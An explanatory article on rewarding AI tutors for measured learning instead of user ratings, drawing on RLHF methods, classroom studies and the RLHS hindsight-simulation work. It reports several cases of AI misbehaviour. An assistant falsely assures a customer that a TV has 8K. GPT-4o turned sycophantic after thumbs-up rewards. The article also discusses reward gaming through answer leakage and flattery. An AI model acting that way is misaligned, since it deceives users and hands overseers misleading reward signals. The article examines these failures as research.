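# Rewarding AI assistants for what users learn instead of how users rate them

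## What it means to reward an assistant for what its user learns

An AI assistant such as ChatGPT is a language model, a program that produces text piece by piece, which its developers have trained further to answer questions and follow instructions. Much of that further training uses people's opinions of the model's replies. Someone reads one or two replies and records how good they look. This kind of judgement is called a satisfaction rating when it is given right after the reply or the conversation. Satisfaction ratings are sensible to train on for many uses, because people can often judge a reply, such as a packing list they asked for, at a glance.

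Teaching is a harder case because the result of a lesson shows only later, when the learner has to work without help. A student can enjoy a clear explanation, rate it highly and then fail the next problem, and human studies have found this kind of mismatch between ratings and learning. Some researchers therefore propose training tutoring and explaining models on an outcome reward, which developers compute from what the learner can do after the interaction instead of from the learner's rating.

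### Training on ratings

The standard way to train an assistant on people's opinions is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the version OpenAI used to turn GPT-3 into an assistant that follows instructions. OpenAI hired 40 contractors to write good answers to about 13,000 prompts (the text a user types in), and trained the model to imitate them. The contractors then ranked several of the model's own answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. OpenAI used these rankings to train a second model, the reward model, to predict which of two answers a contractor would prefer. Finally, the assistant answered prompts without human involvement, the reward model scored each answer, and the training algorithm adjusted the assistant to make high-scoring answers more likely.

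The reward model turns comparisons into numbers using the Bradley-Terry model, a formula described in *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023). If two replies have rewards r₁ and r₂, the probability that a person prefers the first is exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)). This probability depends only on the difference between the rewards, so people should prefer the first reply about 73% of the time if it scores one point more than the second. Developers fit the reward model by finding the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. During the last step, they also subtract a penalty from the reward that grows as the assistant drifts from the model it started as, because the reward model is accurate only for text resembling what people compared.

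Two later methods recur in work on tutoring. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, does not use a separate reward model. It trains the assistant on pairs of replies to the same prompt, one better and one worse, making the better reply more likely relative to the worse one. The adjustments are largest for pairs that the assistant currently ranks in the wrong order.

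*DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on training models to solve mathematics problems, introduced group-relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model attempts the same task several times, and each attempt is scored. The update then makes attempts that scored above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely. GRPO needs only a numerical score at the end of each attempt, so a test result can serve as the score.

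*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes RLHF as now just one of three parts of this stage of training. It comes after imitation of good answers and alongside a newer method that rewards a model when a checker verifies that its answer is correct, as in mathematics. An outcome reward for teaching resembles that newer method, except that the learner's answer, not the model's, has to be right, and the model can influence it only through what it writes.

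### The assistance dilemma

Teachers have long faced the problem of how much to help, which Koedinger and Aleven named the "assistance dilemma" in 2007. LearnLab's *Assistance dilemma* describes the risks of giving too little or too much help. Learners who get too little flounder, get frustrated and waste time. Too much help gives them information they would not have found alone, but they may disengage or form no lasting memory of it, because the teacher has done the part of the work that produces learning.

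If a student is stuck on 3x + 5 = 20, a tutor that replies "think about it some more" may not help at all. One that replies "subtract 5, divide by 3, so x = 5" has done the exercise for them. A tutor that asks how to get rid of the 5 gives an amount of help between these two, which is too little for a student who has never seen an equation and may be too much for one who has only lost track of the steps. Koedinger and Aleven thought researchers would have to work out the best level of help for a given goal and state of knowledge, and did not expect either side in the debate over direct instruction to win.

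Ordinary assistants strongly favor helping. *The Assistance Dilemma* (Macina, Kapur and Sachan, 2026) gives two reasons. Language models first learn from text full of questions followed directly by answers, and RLHF then usually rewards one reply at a time. To someone judging only that reply, a question whose benefit appears four turns later looks like a failure to answer.

That argument applies only to how people usually collect ratings. A developer could ask experienced teachers to compare replies and tell them to prefer the good hint. Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025), in *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, object that preference data for tutoring are costly and often proprietary, and that earlier methods mostly trained on single turns. Even without those drawbacks, the teacher would still be predicting that a hint will work, whereas an outcome reward replaces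 that prediction with some kind of check.

### One reward, from lesson to model update

Suppose a model has to teach a student how to work out an original price from a sale price. The student first takes a 20-question pre-test and gets 8 right, or 40%. The model then teaches the lesson in a conversation, explaining, asking questions and correcting mistakes. Afterwards, the student takes a post-test of the same kind and gets 11 right, or 55%.

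A plain difference of 15 percentage points treats all learners alike, though someone who starts at 90% could never improve by that much. Researchers therefore often use the normalized learning gain, which Macina and colleagues credit to Hake (1998). It divides the improvement by the largest improvement that was possible:

normalized gain = (post-test − pre-test) / (1 − pre-test)

For this learner the calculation is (0.55 − 0.40) / (1 − 0.40) = 0.15 / 0.60 = 0.25, which means the learner made a quarter of the improvement needed for a perfect score.

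The formula can exaggerate small changes when the initial score is high. A learner who goes from 90% to 95% has a gain of 0.5, twice that of the learner above, for answering one more question in 20 correctly. The problem is worse for losses. A fall from 90% to 80%, or two more wrong answers in 20, gives −0.10 / 0.10 = −1. Macina and colleagues avoid this by dividing only when the score has risen. When it has fallen, they use the plain difference, here −0.10.

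The gain of 0.25 can now serve as the reward, which GRPO compares with the rewards from other lessons. Suppose the model teaches the same topic in four separate conversations, with gains of 0.25, 0.10, 0.05 and 0. Their average is 0.10, and their standard deviation, the typical distance from that average, is about 0.094. The first lesson's gain is 1.6 standard deviations above the average, so the update makes the tutor's side of that conversation more likely. The lesson with a gain of 0.10 has no effect because it matches the average, and the tutor's side of the other two becomes less likely. The updated model then teaches a new batch of lessons, and the cycle repeats.

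For the comparison to be fair, the four learners have to start from the same point. This is one reason why it matters so much who takes the test. The score can come from three places:

- A fitted prediction. No test takes place. A statistical model that has learned from many past answers estimates how likely the learner is to get the next question right after reading a given reply. This extends knowledge tracing, the established practice of estimating from a learner's past answers how likely the next one is to be correct.
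- A simulated student. A second language model plays the learner, takes part in the lesson and sits the test. Developers can return it to the same starting point as often as they like, and several groups have trained tutors on simulated tests.
- A real student. A person has the lesson and sits the test. Nobody can give that person the same first lesson four times, so any comparison has to run across different people.

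*Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (Adak, Hazra and colleagues, 2026), a survey of tutoring systems built on language models, argues that claims about learning need evidence from real learners and that models standing in for learners cannot supply that evidence. Of the 88 studies coded for the survey, 77 evaluated the quality of the teaching itself, but only 34 measured any later result for the learner or the task. Only 15 trained a model specifically for tutoring.

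### What the post-test asks

A post-test score also depends on which questions the test contains and when the learner takes it. Suppose the lesson showed that a jacket costing 80 euros after a 20% discount originally cost 100 euros. The easiest test to arrange asks the learner for the original price again. A correct answer may show understanding, but a learner who only remembers the number 100 will also pass.

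Near transfer is success on a new problem that needs the same method as the one taught. For example, the learner might have to find the original price of a phone that costs 270 euros after a 10% discount, where remembering "100" doesn't help. Macina and colleagues build such variants by changing the numbers or the story while keeping the structure of the solution. Near transfer doesn't show whether the learner has only picked up a routine for price tags or would also recognise the method in a less familiar setting, such as a question about a population that has shrunk by a fifth.

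Retention is what the learner can still do after a delay of days, weeks or months. A retention test may reuse the questions from the first post-test. Most people who ask for teaching presumably want to retain what they learn, but research measures retention least, and Adak and colleagues found evidence on transfer and delayed retention especially limited.

### Noise, delay and gaming

Anyone using one of these scores as a reward needs to know how noisy it is, how late it arrives and how easily a model can raise it without teaching the user anything.

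Noise is the part of a score that would change even if the teaching stayed the same. It can come from lucky guesses, a bad night's sleep, or a few questions of a type the learner happens to like. If each of the 20 answers in the sale-price example is an independent draw, chance alone gives the difference between the two tests a standard deviation of about 16 percentage points, so the learner's rise of 15 points could easily be luck. Averaging over more learners helps, but halving the noise takes four times as many. Repeating a test is easier with a simulated student, and Macina and colleagues have theirs attempt each post-test problem 16 times. A fitted prediction gives the same number whenever it receives the same text, so it has no noise in this sense, but it can still be wrong in the same direction every time, and averaging doesn't correct that.

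Delay is the time between the lesson and the score. A fitted prediction is available as soon as the reply exists, and a simulated student can take its test within the training run. A real student's post-test comes at the end of the session at the earliest, and a retention test comes weeks later. These longer delays are a problem for methods like GRPO, which learn from lessons that the current version of the model has just given. Such methods also need many lessons. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues run eight simulated conversations for each problem, so one pass through their 10,000 training problems would take 80,000 lessons. If a school supplied that many real lessons, each with a test three weeks later, the model would have changed long before the scores arrived.

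Delay also causes trouble within a lesson, because one score at the end has to cover everything the tutor wrote. In its basic form, GRPO gives every word of an attempt the same credit. An excellent hint in the third turn and a confusing remark in the ninth are therefore credited equally, and the difference between them emerges only over many lessons. Developers can make training easier by scoring each turn separately. Adak and colleagues warn that such frequent rewards are also easier to game, whereas delayed outcomes are closer to learning but noisier.

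Gaming means raising the measured reward without raising the learning it is meant to measure. A model can do this without intending to, because training makes whatever scored well more likely. If flattery scores well, the model will flatter more. In April 2025 OpenAI released a ChatGPT update that it said included an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The updated model was overly supportive and insincere, and OpenAI wrote in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". The clicks may not have been the only cause, because the update combined several changes. OpenAI judged that together these changes had weakened its main reward signal (quoted in Willison, 2025).

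Outcome rewards also have weaknesses. If the post-test repeats the tutored problem while the conversation is still in view, the tutor can raise the score most easily through answer leakage, which means giving the learner the solution outright or leaving only a trivial step. A model fitted to predict students' answers may respond to phrases that accompanied correct answers in its data but did not cause them. A simulated student may improve after prompts that would not help a person, and Adak and colleagues point out that a tutor can then be rewarded for the wrong thing without anyone noticing. Real students are harder to fool, but their tests cover only some of what a student could learn. If a test has six question types, a tutor that drills those six will raise the marks, but the marks will then be evidence of little beyond skill at those types.

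## Human studies that compare ratings with learning

Most colleges ask students to rate their teachers and also give those students exams, so researchers can check whether students learn the most from the highest-rated teachers. Researchers have also run experiments in which students learn the same material in two ways and, more recently, experiments in which only some learners have an AI assistant. Higher ratings go with better test results in some of these studies and worse results in others. The relationship depends largely on how hard the lesson felt to students and how long afterward they were tested.

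### The same physics lesson taught in two ways

The clearest mismatch between ratings and learning comes from introductory physics courses at Harvard. *Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning* (Deslauriers et al., 2019) compared lectures with active instruction, in which students try to solve problems in small groups before the instructor explains the solution. The lecturers were experienced and highly rated, so students were not comparing active instruction with a bad lecture. Both versions of each class had the same content and handouts.

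The experiment took place over two consecutive classes in week 12 of a 15-week semester. The researchers randomly split the students into two groups, each with its own room and instructor. In the first class, on static equilibrium (the forces on objects at rest), one group had active instruction and the other had a lecture. In the second class, on fluids, the groups swapped methods. Every student experienced both methods and each instructor used both, so a stronger group or a more likeable instructor could not explain a difference between the methods.

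Deslauriers and McCarty explain in *Are students learning as much as they think they are?* that at the end of each class, students rated how much they agreed with statements such as "I feel like I learned a great deal from this lecture". The students then took a multiple-choice test on the main concepts. The team repeated the experiment the following semester. Almost 150 students took part, according to The Hechinger Report's *College students often don't know when they're learning*.

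The students scored higher after active instruction but felt they had learned more from the lecture. They also enjoyed the lecture more and thought its instructor was more effective. Deslauriers told the Harvard Gazette that actual learning and the feeling of learning were "strongly anticorrelated". The design supports this claim when comparing the two teaching methods, but it does not show that the most satisfied students within a class had learned the least.

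Training an AI tutor on these ratings would have taught it to lecture. But the experiment covered only one lesson of each kind, and students took the test minutes after the teaching, so it cannot show which students remembered more a month later. Students may also change their minds as they get used to a method. Deslauriers said that overall course evaluations rose in all the Harvard courses that his group had converted to active learning. That is his own account, without a comparison group, but it fits the idea that students rate demanding teaching higher once they have seen it work. People who rate a chatbot's reply right after reading it have not yet had a chance to see whether it helped them learn.

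Other studies suggest that students in active classes often, but not always, feel they have learned less. In *Instructor facilitation mediates students’ negative perceptions of active learning instruction*, 77% of students in lecture-based courses agreed that they had learned a great deal, compared with 67.5% in courses with a lot of group work. These are survey answers from existing courses, so other differences between the courses may explain part of the gap.

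Medical students reacted the other way in a randomized crossover trial, *Active Versus Passive Learning in Large-Group Sessions in Medical School*. They felt they had learned more in the active session, and their answers to all four questions favored it on both teaching days. The researchers suggest that people with a bachelor's degree and a year of medical school may be better judges of their own learning, though the different subject matter could also explain the result.

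Ratings can also fail to reflect a difference in learning. Allen and Baughman (2016), in *Active Learning in Research Methods Classes Is Associated with Higher Knowledge*, randomized tutorial groups to one of two statistics workshops. Some groups took part in a computer-based experiment and analyzed their own class's data, while the others heard about the experiment and analyzed a ready-made dataset. Students who took part had more knowledge and confidence, but they did not give better evaluations or report more satisfaction. Only 39 students completed the questionnaire, so the study could easily have missed a modest difference in the ratings.

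### Ratings and exam results across whole courses

For decades, the standard evidence favored student ratings. It comes from college courses with many parallel sections, which have different instructors but the same exam. Researchers calculate each section's average rating and average exam score, then measure how closely the two are correlated. A correlation of 1 would mean that scores rise exactly in step with ratings, and a correlation of 0 would mean that ratings don't help predict scores.

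In 1981 Cohen combined the results of 68 such studies in a meta-analysis and found a correlation of 0.43 between exam scores and the overall rating of the instructor. He concluded that students do "a pretty good job" of telling teachers apart by how much they have learned. In a 1989 meta-analysis, Feldman looked at ratings of particular qualities and found correlations as high as 0.57, for preparation and organization. But Uttl, White and Gonzalez (2017), in *Meta-analysis of faculty's teaching effectiveness*, went back to the data behind these results and concluded that ratings and learning are not related.

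The studies disagree partly because many of them were small. More than a third of the studies in Cohen's collection had ten or fewer sections, and some had only five. With five sections, chance can produce almost any correlation. Bendig published two studies of introductory psychology in 1953, each with five sections, and the correlations were 0.89 and −0.80. One of the largest studies in the collection, with 190 sections of a microeconomics course, had a correlation of 0.04.

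Cohen's average gave a five-section study as much weight as one with a hundred sections. This matters more because journals prefer statistically significant findings, so chance results in both directions are not equally likely to be published. A five-section study needs a correlation of about 0.88 to be significant by the usual standard, while a 50-section study needs only about 0.28. Published small studies will therefore tend to report very large correlations. Uttl and colleagues found this pattern in all three earlier datasets they re-analyzed, and corrected for it by estimating what a very large study would have found.

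The second reason is that students usually choose their sections. If able students tend to choose a particular professor, that section will do well in the exam regardless of the teaching. If those students also give higher ratings, perhaps because they get good marks, ratings and exam scores will rise together even if the professor taught them nothing extra. Some studies deal with this by adjusting exam scores for what students knew or could do before the course.

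Uttl and colleagues also ran a new meta-analysis of 97 studies, 34 of which made such an adjustment. The table gives the main correlations from the old and new analyses.

| Data | Correlation before correcting for small studies | Correlation after the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Cohen (1981), overall rating of the instructor | 0.43 | 0.27 |
| Feldman (1989), preparation and organization | 0.57 | 0.05 |
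| Clayson (2009), overall rating of the instructor | 0.33 | 0.06 |
| Uttl and colleagues, all 97 studies | 0.23 | 0.12 |
| Uttl and colleagues, the 34 studies that adjust for prior ability | 0.16 | −0.06 |

The corrected figure for all 97 studies has a 95% confidence interval of 0.03 to 0.21, which indicates a weak positive relation. For the 34 studies that adjust for ability, the interval is −0.17 to 0.07, which includes zero. Removing two studies with extreme negative correlations, of −0.94 and −0.75, leaves the corrected results almost unchanged, at 0.11 and −0.05.

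The finding that ratings and learning "are not related" is therefore fair for the best-controlled studies but slightly too strong for the whole collection. A correlation of 0.12 means that ratings account for little more than 1% of the variation in exam scores, so a college would learn very little about a particular professor from them. All these studies also measure learning by the exam at the end of the course, which has its own problems as a measure.

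### When good exam results do not last

At the United States Air Force Academy, the registrar randomly assigns students to sections of compulsory courses, so they cannot choose their professors. They must also take later courses that build on the earlier ones. Even a humanities major who had a poor calculus teacher has to take more mathematics and several engineering courses. Carrell and West (2010) used this arrangement in *Does Professor Quality Matter?* to track professors' effects beyond the final exam. Their data cover 10,534 students and 421 professors.

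Carrell and West concentrated on introductory calculus, where grading was unusually uniform. All sections had the same syllabus and exams, and professors divided the marking by question, so one person marked question 1 for every student. A generous professor therefore could not raise the marks of a whole class. For each professor, they estimated the "value added", or how much better or worse the professor's students did than their backgrounds would predict. They estimated it once for the calculus course and again for the later courses that required calculus.

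The professors had small but detectable effects on their students' results. A professor one standard deviation better than average raised calculus results by about 5% of a standard deviation, or roughly half a point on a 100-point scale. Calculus professors affected results in later courses by about as much, but the professors whose students did well in calculus were generally not those whose students did well afterwards.

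Professors with higher student ratings tended to have higher value added in calculus but lower value added in later courses. When Carrell and West ranked the professors by students' ratings of how effectively each one helped them learn, the ranking had a correlation of 0.36 with value added in calculus and −0.31 with value added in the later courses. The other questions showed the same pattern. For example, professors whose average rating on "amount you learned in the course" was one point higher had value added 0.59 standard deviations higher in calculus and 0.47 lower in later courses. One professor ranked sixth in the ratings and seventh for results in calculus, but last for results in later courses.

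Professors with more than three years' experience showed the reverse pattern. Their students did worse in calculus, by 0.79 standard deviations of value added, and better in later courses, by 0.66. Carrell and West can only speculate about why. All professors saw the exam in advance, so newer ones may have kept closely to what it covered while experienced ones taught the subject more broadly. Students whose first course was easy may also have developed poor study habits, and those who did badly in calculus may have worked harder afterwards to raise their grades.

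The last explanation is a reason for caution about calling the later results "deep learning", as Carrell and West do, because a student who works harder after a bad grade has not necessarily had better teaching. The statistical evidence is also weaker than their summary, in which professors who raise immediate results "harm" later ones. Their direct estimate of the covariance between the two kinds of value added (a measure of whether they rise and fall together) is −0.0004, with an interval from −0.0051 to 0.0043. That interval includes both zero and 0.0028, the value expected if gains in calculus carried over completely. The evidence for a negative relation between ratings and later results is stronger, since all six rating questions gave a negative result, though three were significant only at the 10% level.

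Carrell and West's estimates also help in interpreting the weak correlations that Uttl and colleagues found. The estimates imply that in a calculus section of 20 students, the professor accounts for only about 4% of the variation in average scores left after adjusting for students' backgrounds. The rest comes from differences between individual students and from whatever else affects a whole class, such as a disruptive group. Even a rating that measured the professor's contribution perfectly would therefore have a correlation of only about 0.21 with the section's average score. Professors may differ more at colleges without a uniform syllabus, but a correlation of 0.12 is clearly weaker evidence against ratings than it first appears. The studies that adjust for ability are still evidence against ratings, because even the top of their interval, 0.07, is only a third of 0.21.

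The academy's results suggest that immediate test scores, like ratings, can be a poor basis for an outcome reward. A developer who replaced satisfaction ratings with an immediate post-test could still reward an assistant that teaches like the calculus professor who ranked seventh on the exam but last on later coursework.

### AI help and the test without it

The gap between immediate and lasting success can be wider with an AI assistant, because the assistant can do the work itself. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, tested this with nearly 1,000 high-school mathematics students in Turkey. The experiment covered about 15% of the curriculum in each of three grades. Students practiced problems in one of three conditions and later took an exam without AI help.

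One group practiced with GPT Base, a chat interface to OpenAI's GPT-4 much like ordinary ChatGPT. A second group used GPT Tutor, which had the same model but was instructed to give hints instead of answers. Teachers contributed to those instructions. The control group had only its usual resources, such as the textbook.

On the practice problems, students with GPT Base did 48% better than the control group, which had no assistant, and those with GPT Tutor did 127% better. On the exam, the GPT Base group did 17% worse than the control group. GPT Tutor's safeguards prevented most of this harm, but its students' advantage in practice did not lead to a comparable advantage on the exam. A developer who used practice scores as a reward would have rated both assistants far above no assistant.

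Bastani and colleagues write that students used the unguarded assistant as a "crutch". Many asked for the answer and copied it. PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* adds that they copied wrong answers too, without understanding the material. Students who used GPT Tutor had to attempt more of the work themselves.

PsyPost reports a significant mismatch between what the students thought they had learned and how they performed, with GPT Base users feeling that they had learned just as much as the others. This is a milder error than the one at Harvard, where students preferred the method that taught them less. It would still mislead a developer who relied on asking students, because their answers would not show that the plain chatbot was leaving them worse off.

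Adults learning a skill for work can also learn less when they use AI. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, asked 52 mostly junior programmers to complete tasks with Trio, a Python library for managing several operations at once that was new to them. A randomly chosen half could use an AI assistant. On a quiz afterwards, taken without the assistant, that half averaged 50% and the others 67%. The programmers with AI finished the tasks about two minutes sooner, a difference that could be due to chance.

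Results in the AI group varied with how people used the assistant. Those who mostly had it write or fix the code averaged below 40% on the quiz, while those who asked about concepts or had it explain its code averaged 65% or more. The programmers chose these approaches themselves, so those who scored higher may have been more interested in learning the library. The groups were also small. Even so, the pattern resembles the difference between GPT Base and GPT Tutor in the study by Bastani and colleagues, who controlled the kind of help students received.

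AI help does not always reduce learning. In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, Pardos and Bhandari (2024) randomly assigned 274 people to practice algebra or statistics problems with hints from ChatGPT, hints from human tutors or no hints. Only the ChatGPT group had significantly larger learning gains than the group without hints, but gains did not differ significantly between the two hint groups. The hints were prepared in advance, so learners had less opportunity to have the AI do the work for them than they would with a chatbot that answers any request.

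Keeping learners interested also doesn't guarantee that they learn more. Adak and colleagues describe a tutoring system by Schmucker and colleagues (2024), in which two language-model agents lead a lesson from a script that teachers can edit. Learners who used it were more engaged than those who only read the material, but the researchers found no significant short-term advantage in learning. An evaluation based on time spent in the conversation, or on how engaging learners said it was, would have favored the tutor over the text.

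### Why easy help feels effective

Several of these mismatches plausibly stem from fluency, psychologists' term for how easily someone takes in information. When an explanation is easy to follow, people can mistake that ease for knowledge they could use later. Struggling with a problem can have the opposite effect, since it makes students very aware of what they do not understand.

Carpenter and colleagues describe experiments that changed only the appearance of the study material. Students expected to do better on a test when the font was clearer or larger, but they did no better. An elegant reply from a chatbot might have the same effect, but we cannot tell from font studies how large it would be in a tutoring conversation.

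Experience does not reliably correct learners' mistakes about which study methods work better. In *On the Difficulty of Mending Metacognitive Illusions*, Yan, Bjork and Bjork (2016) studied interleaving, which means mixing examples of different categories instead of studying one category at a time. Someone learning to recognize painters, for instance, might see works by several artists mixed together. Interleaving usually helps people learn categories, but learners tend to believe it is worse, even after their own results have improved with it. Yan and colleagues found this belief hard to change. They attribute it partly to fluency, or how easy the studying feels, and partly to learners' existing ideas about how studying works.

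Training on more ratings would average out random misjudgements, but not a shared preference for easy help. If most students prefer a full worked solution to a hint that would have taught them more, the reward model will score the solution higher. More comparisons would then train the assistant to give the solution more reliably.

The bias may vary with who gives the ratings and when. The medical students favored the active session, and Harvard's course evaluations apparently improved after whole courses changed. A developer might therefore get more accurate ratings from experienced learners, or by asking students at the end of a term instead of after each reply. But waiting alone is not enough, because the academy's calculus students rated their professors near the end of the course and still tended to prefer those whose students did worse in the courses that followed.

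## The argument for judging advice by its consequences

Students at the Air Force Academy rated their calculus professors near the end of the course, before they could know how well it had prepared them for the next one. To avoid this problem with AI assistants, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) propose in *RLHS* that evaluators see the consequences of advice before rating it. Their method, Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation (RLHS), uses a language model to simulate those consequences, which avoids the practical and ethical difficulties of exposing people to the results of bad advice. They tested RLHS on shopping and similar advice, and an important part of their argument is much weaker when the advice is a lesson.

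### Foresight value and hindsight value

In one test conversation, a customer wanted the cheapest television with 8K resolution. Option A cost $1,860 and option C cost $1,438, and both had 8K. Option B cost $1,010, but its resolution was not listed. An assistant trained on immediate ratings told the customer that B also had 8K, and the customer bought B.

A customer who rates the assistant at this point is rating how they expect the purchase to turn out. Suppose B has a 30% chance of being an 8K television, and buying it is worth 1 to the customer if it is and −1 if it isn't. After the assistant's assurance, the customer puts the chance at 95%, so the purchase seems worth 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90. Its actual expected worth is 0.30 − 0.70 = −0.40. If the assistant had admitted that B's resolution was unknown, the customer would have bought C, which is worth perhaps 0.80 because it costs $428 more.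 Immediate ratings therefore favor the false assurance, by 0.90 to 0.80, while ratings based on the outcome favor the honest answer, by 0.80 to −0.40.

Liang and colleagues call the two quantities foresight value and hindsight value. In simplified notation:

foresight value = Σ b(s | z) × EU(s, z)

hindsight value = Σ P(s) × EU(s, z)

Here s is a possible state of the world, such as "B has 8K", and z is the customer's state of mind after the chat. EU(s, z) is how well a customer who acts on z does, on average, when s is true. The formulas differ only in how they weight the possible states. Foresight value uses the customer's beliefs, b, which the assistant's words can change, while hindsight value uses the probabilities, P, of a world model, a model that predicts what follows from an action.

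The argument requires P to be independent of the assistant's words, which may change what the customer buys but not the prediction of what happens after a given purchase. If the world model is a language model, developers can ensure this by leaving the conversation out of its prompt. Liang and colleagues argue that even an inaccurate world model then gives the assistant no reason to manipulate it, because its errors don't depend on what the assistant writes. But the assistant can still benefit from existing errors. If the world model overrates cheap televisions, training will reward an assistant for steering customers toward them.

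### What the proof covers

The theorem in the appendix to *RLHS* is narrower than this argument. It concerns an evaluator who sees N steps of consequences and misses everything after that. Liang and colleagues assume that the reward at each step lies between a minimum and a maximum, and that each step counts for γ times as much as the one before, with γ below 1. The evaluator's comparison of two assistants can then be wrong by at most

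γ^(N+1) × (maximum reward − minimum reward) / (1 − γ)

Suppose each step is a week, rewards run from 0 to 1 and γ is 0.9. The total rewards of two assistants can then differ by at most 10. An evaluator with no hindsight (N = 0) could be wrong by as much as 9, but the maximum error falls to about 1.1 with 20 weeks of hindsight and 0.05 with 50.

The theorem also assumes that the evaluator is "Boltzmann-rational", meaning they choose the better of two outcomes more reliably when the difference between them is larger, as in the Bradley-Terry model. With enough hindsight, this evaluator's choices get arbitrarily close to those of someone who has seen all the consequences.

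The proof doesn't establish that the world model is accurate or independent of the assistant's words. It also assumes that people who have seen the consequences judge them correctly apart from random error. Its main lesson for teaching is that a short horizon can miss most of what matters, as the academy's later courses showed.

### Training on simulated customers

Liang and colleagues used language models in place of people for nearly all their training experiments. Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta, played the customers, and two smaller Meta models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, were the assistants. Each product had a price and eight features, and the customer could learn about the features only by asking. The customer visited two shops, decided what, if anything, to buy in each, and then chose the shop with the better service.

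With immediate feedback, the simulated customer made this choice from the conversations alone. With "partial hindsight", it first learned whether the product it had bought met its requirements. Liang and colleagues had 10,000 of these comparisons for training each assistant, and used them for both DPO and proximal policy optimization (PPO), the usual RLHF method, in which a reward model scores new replies.

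They then compared customers' satisfaction with true utility, an objective measure of how well the purchase served the customer. As training on immediate feedback continued, satisfaction rose while true utility fell. The table gives the final results for Llama-2-7B, with satisfaction on a normalized scale.

| Training | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, immediate feedback | 0.95 | −0.51 |
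| DPO, partial hindsight | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| PPO, immediate feedback | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO, partial hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| PPO, partial hindsight simulated by the assistant's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

A developer choosing among these five assistants by satisfaction score would have picked the one that served customers worst. PPO also did significantly more damage than DPO under immediate feedback, perhaps because it keeps searching for new replies that the reward model scores too highly. The last row supports the claim that hindsight need not be very accurate, since the small model predicted outcomes less accurately than Llama-3.1-70B but still gave a positive true utility.

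Partial hindsight has a weakness of its own, because customers learn only about the product they bought. In another conversation, a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Option A, at $950, and option B, at $770, both had them. The hindsight-trained assistant said that only A qualified, so the customer paid $180 too much but had no reason to complain, because the dishwasher did have adjustable racks. A learner who passes after a mediocre lesson is in a similar position, because nobody shows them what a better lesson would have achieved.

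Hindsight simulation also improved true utility in restaurant recommendations and advice on online courses. The course setting has the same structure as the shop. Courses have listed features, such as a certificate or mentoring, and the advice is good if the student ends up with a course that has the features they wanted. This differs from tutoring because the simulation doesn't include whether the student would learn anything from the course.

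### The study with people

Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people online to use two versions of Llama-3-8B, one trained with DPO on immediate feedback and the other on partial hindsight. They drew ten shopping scenarios at random from their test set and assigned ten people to each assistant in each scenario. Participants had a requirement to meet, such as 8K resolution, and asked about products by choosing questions from a short menu. The researchers had generated the assistants' answers in advance. Participants decided whether to buy and rated the assistant from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement, everyone gave a second rating, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product.

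| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on partial hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Hindsight rating | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

The difference in immediate ratings is much smaller than chance alone could produce, so a developer could not have used them to tell which assistant was better. All the other differences are large and highly significant. People who gave the hindsight-trained assistant higher immediate ratings also tended to have higher true utility, but the study found no significant relationship for the other assistant.

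This is good evidence that the hindsight-trained assistant gave better shopping advice, but less direct evidence about human ratings. Both assistants learned from Llama-3.1-70B's feedback, so the study doesn't show what training on human ratings would have done. Liang and colleagues compared the simulated customer's preference with those of 30 people in each of ten further scenarios, and it matched the majority's in all ten. But if the true rate of agreement were only 74%, ten matches out of ten would still happen about 5% of the time. The main study also had only ten scenarios with prepared answers, so it sampled people much more thoroughly than it sampled the assistants' behavior.

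Evidence from a working product supports the complaint about immediate ratings. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) reports that developers of conversational models tried predicting which replies would receive a thumbs-up, but found these predictions unsuitable as a direct training reward. Users often gave no thumbs-up to an early clarifying question but did react to the concrete answer that followed, so the predictor scored long answers above questions. Macina and colleagues expected the same bias against questions from ratings of single replies. Users also tended to click at the end of a conversation, when flattery and pleasantries are common.

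*Machine Bullshit* (2025), a follow-up from Liang's group, finds that assistants produce significantly more bullshit after RLHF. It uses the word in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense, for statements made without regard to whether they are true. The assurance about option B is a good example, since the assistant had no information about that option's resolution. The finding strengthens the diagnosis in *RLHS*, but it isn't a further test of the remedy.

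### Why teaching strains the argument

In a shop, the assistant's words can change which television the customer buys, but not that television's resolution. In teaching, the tutor's words are supposed to change the outcome itself, which is what the learner knows or can do. Without the lesson as input, an outcome model would predict the same test score after a good explanation as after a bad one, so GRPO would have no difference in reward to learn from. The model therefore needs the lesson as input, which means the tutor's words can influence its prediction.

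RLHS formally allows this because it separates the model of the world from the model of the person, and only the model of the world has to be independent of the conversation. A tutoring version could meet that condition by marking the test with a fixed answer key. However, the condition protects against much less in tutoring than in shopping.

If a simulated customer is too gullible, it believes the false claim and buys the wrong television, and the mistake is clear once the purchase is checked against the product's real features. But a simulated student's answer is the outcome, so if the student answers correctly after reading a phrase that would teach a person nothing, the answer still counts as correct and no later step reveals the problem. Developers can hide the tutor's words during the test, but some effect of the lesson has to carry over, or the test would not measure teaching.

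Experiments outside education show how badly an outcome model can fail once training optimizes against it. In *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026), one model proposes AI research experiments and is rewarded according to a second model's predictions of how well they will work. When the researchers left the predictor unchanged, its accuracy at picking the better of two proposals fell from 72% to 37% during training, which is worse than chance. A predictor that they repeatedly recalibrated on the results of real experiments was still 61% accurate. The equivalent in tutoring would be to keep testing real students, which is the expense that simulation was meant to avoid.

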